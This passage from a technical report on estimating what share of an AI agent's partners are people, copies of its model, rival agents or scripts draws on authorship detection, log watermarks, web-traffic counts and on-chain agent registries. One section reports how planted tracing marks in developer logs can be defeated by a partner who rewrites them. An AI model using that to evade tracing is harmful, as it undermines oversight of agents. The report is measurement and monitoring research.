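Behaviour also identifies an agent's software rather than its model. Skyvern, another open-source agent, types with a 10-millisecond delay set in its source code, so the delay would stay if someone swapped the underlying model. Behaviour can therefore separate agents from people, but it can't reliably separate copies of one model from rival models.

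### Writing style

Text gives more evidence about the model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single text and asked who or what wrote it (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts.

That specificity doesn't carry over to a partner-mix estimate, because a person who has a chatbot polish an email is still a person. When a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, the best models classified the prose as AI-written about 80% of the time. If a fifth of the people who write to an agent use a model this way, the detector will flag 16% of people as AI, and its specificity for detecting AI partners will be 0.84.

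To tell copies of itself from rivals, an agent has to identify the model its partner runs on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model did so for more than 35% of texts from the other eight developers. The errors were systematic. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, possibly because those models had learned from Claude's outputs. An agent that runs on Claude and relies on these detectors would therefore mistake most of these rivals for copies of itself.

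Naming the exact model is harder still. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Classifiers trained on samples from the candidate models do better, but their accuracy varies by pair. In tests reported in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), where chance accuracy was 50%, the best method separated Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 92% accuracy, but Qwen's 8B and 14B models with only 62%.

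Identifying a partner is easier when the list of candidates is short. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work that picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time from style alone, and another method that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by sending eight specially written prompts. An agent could send such prompts to a sample of its partners, but this method can't be used on stored logs. Many partners' messages are also very short. Desai and colleagues' texts averaged 751 words, while a hotel's reply of "Yes, late checkout is fine" gives a classifier almost no information.

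### Marked text in a developer's logs

A model's developer can check its logs, which record what its models read, instead of guessing from style. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use such logs to trace harmful agents. An authorised party plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the developer to search for that text in logs from the few minutes around then.

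The same method could count copies. A business would put a different random reference code in its agent's email to each supplier in a sample, and the developer would report how many of the codes appeared in other customers' sessions. The search would have to exclude the agent's own sessions because they contain every code.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into conversations when the other side didn't filter its input. Ordinary processing can still destroy a code, for example when speech recognition mishears it or a summary drops it. A match doesn't prove that the partner was a copy either, since a person may have pasted the email into a chatbot. And a model that runs on the partner's own servers doesn't appear in any developer's logs.

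Partners who rewrite their input on purpose defeat exact codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested marks that survive rewording, such as a combination of topic and tone. They planted five marks per conversation and counted a match when the search found at least three. This detected 96.4% of marked conversations and falsely matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. When the partner knew the list of possible marks and rewrote them, the detection rate fell to 19%.

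These figures can't be used directly as sensitivity and specificity, because the 1.5% is the false-match rate for each session in the log, not for each partner. If 1,000 other sessions are open during the search, about 15 will match by accident. An investigator can sift through 15 candidates, but someone counting copies would get a match on nearly every search, whether or not the partner was a copy. Random codes are better for counting.

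### Correcting one share

Suppose a detector flags a share q of partners as AI agents, and the true share is p. The flagged group consists of the agents it catches and the other partners it flags by mistake:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which face the same problem.

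Suppose the detector flags 12% of partners and its sensitivity is 0.60. If its specificity is 0.98, the estimated share of agents, p, is 0.10 / 0.58, or 17.2%. If its specificity is 0.90, p is 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%. In both cases the detector flags 120 of every 1,000 partners, but the first case has 103 agents and 17 false flags, and the second has 24 agents and 96 false flags. When agents are a minority, false flags can outnumber correct ones even if the false-flag rate is low.

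If the specificity were 0.88, the formula would give a share of zero, and at any lower specificity it would give a negative share. A negative share means that the error rates don't fit these partners or that the sample is too small, and rounding it up to zero hides the problem.

In the earlier example, 11% of partners across coding, support and buying carried an agent label. If those labels came from a detector with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected total is 15.5%. The corrected share in coding is zero, because the detector flagged 2% of partners there and false flags alone would produce that figure. If the error rates are the same in every stratum, the analyst can correct either the strata or the total with the same result, but otherwise each stratum needs its own correction before weighting.

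The corrected share is less certain than the raw one. If the analyst measured sensitivity on n₁ known agents and specificity on n₂ known others, and labelled n records, the variance is approximately

Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₂] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,200 labelled records and 200 known cases of each kind, the 17.2% estimate has a 95% interval of 12.6% to 21.9%. Even with unlimited records and the same known cases, the margin would be 3.4 points either way, so past a certain point money is better spent on more known cases than on labelling more records.

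The formula can work without identifying any individual agent. In the telecom carrier example, 98% of the agent's traffic was on the new browser version two days after the update. Suppose 15% of customers had updated by then, and 32% of all traffic was on the new version. Using the new version as a detector gives a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.85, so the agent's share of traffic is 0.17 / 0.83, or about 20%.

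### Correcting several shares at once

With more than two types, a confusion matrix takes the place of sensitivity and specificity. Each column shows how the labeller treats partners of one true type. Here is an invented one for an agent that meets people, copies and rivals, with many rivals mistaken for copies:

| Label given | True person | True copy | True rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98% | 10% | 10% |
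| Copy | 1% | 85% | 35% |
| Rival | 1% | 5% | 55% |

If M is the matrix, p the list of true shares and q the list of labelled shares, then q = M × p, so p = M⁻¹ × q. Suppose the labels come out as 71.6% people, 16.2% copies and 12.2% rivals. The true shares are then 70% people, 10% copies and 20% rivals, so there are twice as many rivals as copies, although the raw labels show more copies. The copy label's 16.2% is made up of 1% of the people, 85% of the copies and 35% of the rivals, or 0.7 + 8.5 + 7.

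This correction works poorly when two types look alike. Suppose 400 partners are already known to be agents, half of them are copies, and the labeller correctly labels 85% of the copies. If it also labels 35% of rivals as copies, the corrected share of copies has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If it labels 75% of rivals as copies, as it might when many rivals write like Kimi K3, the margin is 39 points, and the interval runs from 11% to 89%. The margin grows because the correction divides the sampling error by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

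With equal numbers of both models in the test, the 92% accuracy in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* multiplies the sampling error in the estimated mix by about 1.2, and the 62% accuracy by about 4.

It is usually best to merge the types that look alike. In the table above, the labeller recognises 90% of copies and 90% of rivals as some kind of agent, so their combined share of 30% can be estimated well even if the split between them can't be estimated reliably. An analyst who needs separate figures should fit shares that are constrained to be non-negative and add up to 100%, since inverting the matrix doesn't guarantee shares that meet both conditions.

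Covering all five partner types requires 20 separate error rates, each measured on partners whose type is known. To get known cases of people, copies and rivals, an analyst can recruit volunteers and run test agents through the same channel. Agents that sign their requests are a free source of known cases, but they may be the easiest agents to recognise, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Error rates for malicious partners are the hardest to measure, because the known cases have to include attackers that no detector flags.

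### When error rates go out of date

The correction allows the partner mix to change, but it assumes that the labeller's error rates for each partner type stay the same. New models break that assumption quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% from Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, but it attributed nearly all texts from the next release, K3, to Claude. A confusion matrix measured on K2.5 would have been badly wrong for K3, two releases later.

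A detector's error rates can also change when no individual agent changes. Its sensitivity to "AI agents" is an average over the products in that class, weighted by how common each is, and that mix can shift quickly. Sessions from Muse rose more than 30-fold in September 2026 while other agents stayed broadly flat. Suppose a detector catches 10% of agents that pose as browsers and 90% of other agents. If the agents posing as browsers start at 2% of agent partners and grow 30-fold while the others stay flat, they will make up 38%, and the detector's sensitivity will fall from 0.88 to 0.60. If the detector then flags 12% of partners, an analyst who still uses 0.88, with a specificity of 0.98, will estimate that 11.6% are agents, when the correct estimate is 17.2%.

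Replacing the labelling model also changes the error rates. In Desai and colleagues' tests, accuracy at judging who wrote a text's prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A chart that combines shares labelled by different models will show a trend even if the partners haven't changed. To avoid this, the analyst should keep a sample of old records, where privacy rules allow, and relabel it with the new model.

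### When the error rates are unknown

Often nobody has measured the error rates for the channel in question. The analyst can then choose a plausible range for each and report every share that is consistent with them. This table shows the corrected share when a detector flags 12% of partners:

| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
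| 0.50 | 5.0% | 15.6% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| 0.60 | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 12.4% |

The corrected share rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity, so it ranges from 2.5%, with the lowest specificity and highest sensitivity, to 22.4%, with the highest specificity and lowest sensitivity. Sampling error widens this range. With 1,200 records, the flagged share could be anywhere from 10.2% to 13.8%, and using those values in the same two cases gives a corrected share of 0.2% to 26%.

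An honest report would state the raw figure, the assumed ranges and the result. For example, it might say that the detector flagged 12% of partners as agents, and that if its sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.9 and its specificity between 0.90 and 0.99, between 0.2% and 26% of partners are agents. Anyone who quotes only the 12% is assuming that the false positives and false negatives cancel out.

In this example, most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so a test on a few hundred partners known to be people would narrow it most. Another option is to check random samples of the flagged partners and of the rest, for instance by phoning suppliers and asking whether a person handles their inbox. If 86% of the flagged partners and 8% of the others turn out to be agents, the estimated share of agents is 0.12 × 0.86 + 0.88 × 0.08, or about 17%. This method doesn't require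 error rates from other sources, but it relies on truthful answers.

Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Agent A in the opening section scores higher than agent B only if copies make up more than half of its partners, so B is the better choice if at most 26% of partners are agents of any kind. A range this wide for malicious partners would not help in deciding about the agent that breaks even when 1.3% of its encounters are malicious.

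## Using traffic records from websites and shops

An analyst without deployment logs can use traffic records from the websites and shops that agents visit. Several firms handle or inspect traffic for large numbers of websites and publish counts of who visits. The counts are recent and very large, and some split agents by product, but they seem to contradict one another. In June 2026, bots made most of the requests for web pages on one large network, yet by one estimate AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders.

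### Who counts, and whose sites they see

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, so it can count every request to the sites that use it. Its public dashboard, Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights*, splits requests for web pages by type of client. HUMAN Security and DataDome inspect visitors to their customers' sites and help decide which to let in. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2025. A summary of it, *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), reports more than 1 quadrillion interactions from about 1,200 customers. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) uses data from more than 400 companies. Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) counts the orders that agents completed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday at shops whose orders Forter screens for fraud.

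All four firms sell protection against bots or fraud, which gives them a reason to emphasize growth but doesn't make their counts wrong. Fortune (2026) repeated HUMAN's finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. Even so, these agents made up only about 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN saw in 2025, while crawlers that collect training data made up 67.5%.

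People also confuse the denominators when they repeat such figures. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes a HUMAN executive who put agents at about 2% of all the traffic the firm observed. Agents can't make up 2% of all traffic if they make up only 1.7% of the AI-driven part, so the 2% is probably the 1.7% figure, rounded and applied to the wrong total.

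The firms' customers aren't a random sample of websites, because sites pay for bot protection when they have something that bots target, such as prices, tickets or accounts. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's report involved retail, media or travel. Individual sites can also be far from any average. At one customer described in TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind* (2026), agents accounted for 9.75% of all traffic over 30 days.

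The firms also define "agent" differently. DataDome includes crawlers, which fetch pages in bulk and never buy anything. Two Meta crawlers sent 12.4 billion of the nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests it recorded in the third quarter of 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Agentic browsers, DataDome's term for agents that operate a browser for a user, sent 58.2 million requests in September. HUMAN's monthly series covers only agents that act for someone. Meta led both firms' counts that autumn, through its crawlers in DataDome's and its personal agent in HUMAN's.

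Agents in disguise, which the firms mostly count as people, also make the human share look larger than it is.

### Most of the requests, hardly any of the orders

In June 2026, bots made 57.5% of requests for HTML on Cloudflare's network and people made 42.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*. HTML is the file that holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser then fetches the page's images, fonts and scripts, often dozens of files, while a crawler may fetch only the HTML. When Cloudflare counted every kind of request over the same period, bots made 34% and people 66%, as heise online's *Bots übernehmen Internet früher als gedacht* points out.

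Cloudflare's Matthew Prince credited agents with pushing bot requests past human ones, but agents can't account for much of the bot total. Cloudflare found that AI bots of all kinds averaged 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. Even if that share had doubled by June, AI bots would have made only about one in seven bot requests. The other bot requests came from search crawlers, price scrapers, monitoring tools, attack scripts and other software that was on the web long before language models.

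Agents that visit shops mostly browse. In HUMAN's data for October 2026, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Checkout requests roughly doubled that month, but total agent traffic grew 2.6-fold, so the checkout share must have fallen from about 2.5%. Consumers' attitudes fit this pattern. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

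*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) estimates that agents placed one order in 6,150. A rough check against payment data suggests this is plausible. Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, against $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is one dollar in 2,000. Agents' orders average $218 in Forter's data, against $98 for direct purchases, so one dollar in 2,000 means about one order in 4,400. If Stripe's total grew over the year, agents' share was smaller still.

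*美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary article on American Black Friday spending, gives a competing figure 25 times as high, with agents making 0.4% of online transactions and accounting for 0.2% of their value. The article's summary credits Forter, but these numbers imply that agents' orders are half the average size, whereas Forter found them to be more than twice as large as other orders. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) states that agents made less than 1% of transactions, which is compatible with both estimates.

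An invented shop shows how the traffic figures and the order figures can hold at once. Suppose it receives 10 million page requests.

| Requests | Rate applied | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 42.5% of all (Cloudflare, June 2026) | 4,250,000 |
| From bots | 57.5% of all (Cloudflare, June 2026) | 5,750,000 |
| From AI bots | 4.2% of all (Cloudflare, 2025) | 420,000 |
| From agents acting for a user | about 0.3% of AI requests (DataDome, third quarter of 2026) | 1,260 |
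| From those agents, at checkout | 1.9% of agent requests (HUMAN, October 2026) | 24 |

If a checkout takes five requests, agents attempt about 5 orders. If people view 20 pages per visit and buy on 3% of visits, they place about 6,400 orders. Agents then place one in 1,300 of all orders if every attempt succeeds, and one in 6,400 if only one does.

The fourth rate is the least reliable. Replacing DataDome's 0.3% with HUMAN's 1.7% gives about 27 agent orders, or one in 240, which is close to the 0.4% estimate. A chain of published rates can therefore produce a result near either figure, depending on whose count of agents it uses. The share of orders is better estimated directly from order data.

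Headlines about "AI traffic" to shops often refer to people who clicked through from an AI service. Adobe, for example, found that such traffic to American retailers rose 91% in a year. A partner mix should count these visitors as people.

### Which agents visit

The agents sending the most traffic changed within five months. In May 2026, Perplexity's Comet browser sent 47% of the agent traffic HUMAN observed and OpenAI's Atlas browser sent 20.3%, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* (2026). By October, Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, sent 59%, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%. Muse passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days.

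An agent's share of requests can fall even as it sends more of them. In HUMAN's data, ChatGPT Agent dropped from 28.5% of agent requests in September to 15.9% in October, but it sent 44% more requests, so the average shop met it more often.

Published figures for Muse's share run from 33% to 72%.

| Count | Muse's share | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN, early count | 72% | Agent requests, average of daily shares | Unstated, published 28 September |
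| HUMAN, monthly | about 40% | Agent requests | September |
| DataDome | 33% | Agentic-browser requests | September, with Muse detected for nine days |
| HUMAN, monthly | 59% | Agent requests | October |
| Forter | 53% | Completed agent orders | 23–29 November |

DataDome's 33% is Muse's share of agentic browser traffic for all of September, but DataDome could see Muse for only nine days. By Pogorelec's totals, Muse sent about 19.5 million requests in those nine days, or 2.2 million a day. All other agentic browsers sent 38.7 million in the whole month, or 1.3 million a day. Muse therefore had about 63% of the traffic on those nine days. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the other products were growing fast and must have sent more than their monthly average by late September.

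HUMAN's 72% is an average of daily shares, so a quiet day counts as much as a busy one. If the window started when Muse appeared, the average also leaves out the first part of September, when Muse's share was zero. All three firms could be right. A shop that wants to know which agents visit it after September should use the data for all of October.

Completed orders give a different ranking from page requests, except at the top.

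| Product | Agent requests, October (HUMAN) | Completed agent orders, 23–29 November (Forter) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 59% | 53% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 15.9% | 2% |
| Codex browser and Chrome extension | 14.0% | about 0% |
| Comet | 3.6% | about 0% |
| Grok | at most 7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, through a protocol | not listed | 18% |

OpenAI's Codex is a tool for programmers, so its agents can load many pages without buying anything. ChatGPT's orders, by contrast, go through a commerce protocol, a standard that gives the agent direct access to the shop's checkout, so a firm that counts page requests would miss most of these orders.

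Muse changed how agents buy as well as which agents buy. In the week of 7 September, 85% of agent orders in Forter's network went through a protocol. By the week of 23 November, 80% went through the shops' ordinary pages, where the agent clicks and types as a shopper would. Total agent orders grew 16-fold over that period, so protocol orders still roughly quadrupled, while orders through shop pages grew about 85-fold.

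Similar evidence comes from a source that does not sell bot detection. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from AI shopping agents on commercetools, whose software runs online shops, quadrupled month on month in the week around Black Friday and came mainly from personal agents.

### Adjusting a published mix to one shop

Someone who wants to apply HUMAN's October mix to a particular shop has four corrections to make.

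- Client selection. The firm's customers may be in the wrong line of business. In July, publishers received the largest share of agent traffic in HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), and an agent that reads news is a poor guide to one that buys shoes. Where a firm gives results by sector, the analyst can treat sectors as strata and weight them to match the shop's own business.
- Unit. Requests have to become visits or orders, and each product needs its own conversion rate. Muse sent 3.7 times as many requests as ChatGPT Agent. If Muse loaded 10 pages per visit and ChatGPT Agent loaded 30, Muse would have made 11 times as many visits.
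- Region. Meta launched Muse only in the United States. If a European shop has no Muse visitors and the rest of the mix is the same, OpenAI's share of its agent requests rises from 30% to 73%.
- Detection date. A product's share is zero until the firm learns to recognise it. The analyst should find that date and calculate shares only from then on, as with DataDome's nine days.

Cloudflare's figures by country are a poor basis for the regional correction. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) lists bots at 92.8% in Gibraltar, 76.3% in Singapore and 72.4% in Ireland. Singapore and Ireland host many large data centres, so these figures probably reflect where bots' servers are rather than where shoppers live. Likewise, 99.3% of Muse's requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks, whatever city the user was in.

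Traffic records also depend on the season. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, reports that during the Thanksgiving shopping week of 2025, agent traffic on Akamai's network jumped on Black Friday while crawler traffic stayed flat. An estimate based on late November data will overstate agents' share of AI traffic in February, unless agent traffic has grown enough by then to make up the difference.

### From the shop's view to the buyer's

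The data so far cover a website's visitors. Their mix is close to the mix of partners a shop's own agent will meet, but not identical, because most visitors never open the chat window. For an agent that shops for someone, the relevant figure is how often the shops it visits answer with a script, an AI agent or a person.

Both views come from the same table of encounters, divided by different totals. Here is an invented set of 1,000:

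| Visitor | Shop answers with a script | Shop answers with an AI agent | Shop answers with a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 880 | 60 | 30 | 970 |
| Buyer's agent | 27 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 907 | 62 | 31 | 1,000 |

Of the 62 encounters that a shop's AI agent has, 2 are with buyers' agents, or 3.2%. Of the 30 encounters that buyers' agents have, the same 2 are with a shop's AI agent, or 6.7%. Bayes' rule converts one share into the other:

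P(shop's agent | buyer's agent) = P(buyer's agent | shop's agent) × P(shop's agent) / P(buyer's agent)

which here is 3.2% × 6.2% / 3.0% = 6.7%. Traffic reports can help with the last term, the share of all visits that buyers' agents make. They don't give the share of encounters in which a shop answers with an AI agent.

Suppose buyers' agents become ten times as common and keep visiting the same kinds of shop. They now have 20 encounters with shops' AI agents, which still have 60 with people, so buyers' agents go from 3.2% to 25% of a shop agent's partners. AI agents still make up 6.7% of the partners that buyers' agents meet. The rise of Muse could therefore greatly change the mix of partners that shops' agents meet, but we couldn't infer from it whom Muse meets.

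Forter's order data come closest to showing what a buyer's agent encounters. When an agent buys through ordinary store pages or a protocol, a script almost always takes the order. Measured by completed shop purchases, then, a buyer's agent in late 2026 probably dealt almost entirely with scripted bots. The data leave out conversations before a purchase, where an AI assistant is more likely to answer, and shops that blocked the agent, since it placed no orders there.

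Evidence on shops' own AI agents consists mostly of growth rates. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* reports that shoppers used retailers' AI for customer service 126% more during the holiday rush than in the two months before. Salesforce sells such agents. We also can't calculate a share for the table from a growth rate without knowing the starting share.

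A developer can measure the missing shares directly by sampling at random from the shops its agent visited last month and sending each an ordinary question through the channel the agent would use. The developer then labels the kind of partner that answers and corrects the shares for mislabelled partners. If 30% of 200 sampled shops answer with AI, the 95% interval is about 24% to 36% before those corrections.

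The sample should come from visits rather than a list of shops. Suppose 10% of shops answer with an AI agent, but they are large shops that receive 40% of the agent's visits. The agent then meets an AI on 40% of its visits, while a survey that weighted every shop equally would estimate 10%. The record should also include refusals, since a shop that turns the agent away today may answer it next month.

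## Using data from agent marketplaces, payment networks and registries

Traffic records cover agents that visit websites made for people. Agents also pay, hire and message one another through services built for them, and several of these services keep public records that anyone can download in full. Having the full records removes the sampling problem, but a raw count can be many times larger than the number of real encounters, because accounts cost next to nothing and one person can run thousands.

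| Place | What it is | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | A protocol for paying per request | Both wallets, the amount and the time | Who controls the wallets, and what the payer bought |
| CDP Bazaar | Coinbase's catalogue of services that accept x402 | Each listing, its price and the wallet to pay | Whether anyone buys |
| ERC-8004 | A public registry of agents | An identity, its owner's wallet, a link to a description, and reviews | Whether the agent runs, and whether its reviewers ever dealt with it |
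| Moltbook | A social network for agents | Posts, comments, account names and times | Who or what wrote a post, and who read it |

None of these records states whether a partner is a person, a copy, a rival agent or a script.

### Tracing x402 payments

x402 is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast, and the server replies with the code and a price. The agent signs a permission to move that amount, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A firm called a facilitator submits the permission to a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the network's fee.

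*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 280 days of these payments, up to 23 June 2026, on the Base blockchain. Its method has four steps.

1. Identify the payments. Nothing on the ledger marks a transfer as x402. Signed permissions leave a recognisable event, but other software uses them too, and counting every such event gives $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer by any address that ever submitted one gives $42.3 billion. Ling and colleagues required both the event and a facilitator from a public list, which left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.
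2. Find the true payer. The facilitator appears on the ledger as the sender, so they took the wallet that signed the permission instead.
3. Group linked wallets. Wallets go into one group if the same wallet funded them, often with identical amounts, or if their addresses share a deliberately chosen ending. Exchanges don't count as a common funder, since strangers withdraw money from the same exchange. It takes 112 payer wallets to account for half of all payments, but only 3 operators.
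4. Sort each payment by whether the money left the group.

| Class | Meaning | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

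Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group, lnpay, had 337 wallets that paid one central wallet 31.6 million times. The central wallet returned 98.3% of what it received to the wallet that had funded the group. Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious because a small share of the money left the group.

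Payments inside a group don't belong in a partner mix if one operator controls both wallets, just as an agent's own helpers don't. Ling and colleagues don't claim that every group has a single owner, because a platform that holds wallets for many customers can leave the same trace. Either way, at least 85% of the payments can't be treated as dealings between independent parties.

### Why the genuine value is a range

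Ling and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds on how much of the $44.1 million was genuine. The upper bound, $20.3 million, is everything except the provably fictitious payments. The lower bound, $187,861, is the unattributed money paid to services in Coinbase's catalogue. The upper bound is 108 times the lower.

A single figure would require telling faked payments from real ones, and the usual signs of fake trading don't separate them here. Investigators of crypto exchanges look for identical amounts, machine-like timing and wallets funded from the same source. An honest agent that buys data every hour at a tenth of a cent, from a wallet that its platform tops up, shows all three. The remaining test is whether the money reached someone else, which investigators can determine from the ledger for only some payments.

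Both ends of the range could change. The lower end would rise if there were genuine services outside the catalogue, and fall if the grouping missed a link between payer and seller. The upper end includes $7.4 million of internal payments and drops to $12.8 million without them. Ling and colleagues also trained classifiers on payer behaviour, which flagged 88% of the payers in the unattributed class as resembling fakes. They didn't use that result to narrow the range because the people who labelled the training examples may have shared a mistaken idea of what a fake looks like.

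The same approach works for a partner mix. Suppose a marketplace logs 1,000 exchanges, of which 500 are provably fake, 200 are provably genuine and 300 are unresolved. AI agents are the partner in 60 of the genuine exchanges and 250 of the unresolved ones. The share of agents in genuine exchanges is lowest, at 24% (60 of 250), if only the 50 unresolved exchanges without agents are genuine. It is highest, at 69% (310 of 450), if only the 250 unresolved exchanges with agents are genuine. The analyst should report 24% to 69%. Dropping the unresolved exchanges gives 30% (60 of 200) and keeping them all gives 62% (310 of 500), but the true share can lie outside those two figures.

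### Why payment counts are cheap to inflate

The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. An operator who wants a high payment count needs money to move around but gets nearly all of it back. Ling and colleagues estimate that lnpay's operator put in $415,765 and recovered $408,848, so it spent $6,917 on 31.6 million payments.

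A high transaction count also brings rewards. The public index x402scan ranks services by completed transactions, and promoters of several crypto tokens point to payment volume. When the largest facilitator began to charge per payment on 1 January 2026, the daily count had its largest sustained fall of the whole period. That fits the explanation that some payments were made to raise the count, but some of the biggest groups were shutting down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues can't separate the two causes.

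Another warning sign is that the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Growing demand would normally bring in more payers.

### Listings, identities and reviews

Catalogues are just as easy to fill. Coinbase's Bazaar had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they directed payments to only 811 wallets. Of those wallets, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Two sellers that generate listings from templates had posted 77% of the catalogue and together earned about $2,234. When Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a demand for payment, as a working x402 service should.

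ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, in use since January 2026. An owner registers an agent, receives a numbered token and can attach a link to a file that describes the agent's services. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can then rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May.

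| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to any file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without reviews once flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations, or 7%, therefore offered a service another agent could use. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but its classification checks only that the file declares one, so the share that would answer a request is probably lower. Owners who add the link after registration mostly do so within a day, so an identity still empty after a week will probably stay empty.

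Ownership data can make agents look more or less independent than they are. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates supply the descriptions of 85% of the agents that have a usable one, even though the identities are spread over many wallets. On Base, a single account received 6,975 identities, but it belonged to a platform called Nookplot, which passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

The reviews usually include no evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent, so they are not clearly a better record of encounters. On each network, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, where submitting a review costs about a quarter of a cent, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent any agent a USDC payment of the kind that x402 uses.

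Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets traced back to the same first funder. A shared funder is weaker evidence of coordination than the percentages suggest, because a legitimate platform may fund all its customers' wallets from one account, as Ling and colleagues point out. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent reusing the same scores and tags, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

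Agent registrations and reviews are concentrated on different networks. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks in August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the reviews, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the reviews. Weighting networks by registrations would suggest that agents mostly meet on BNB Smart Chain, while weighting by reviews would suggest Base. Both counts are only weakly related to how often agents deal with each other.

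### Who is active on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which used data collected over 40 days ending on 9 March, found 120,811 accounts that had written a post, less than 5% of the registered total. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts only about 185,000 active agents in a much larger dataset of 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that only hundreds of accounts lasted three months or more, while tens of thousands lasted less than two weeks.

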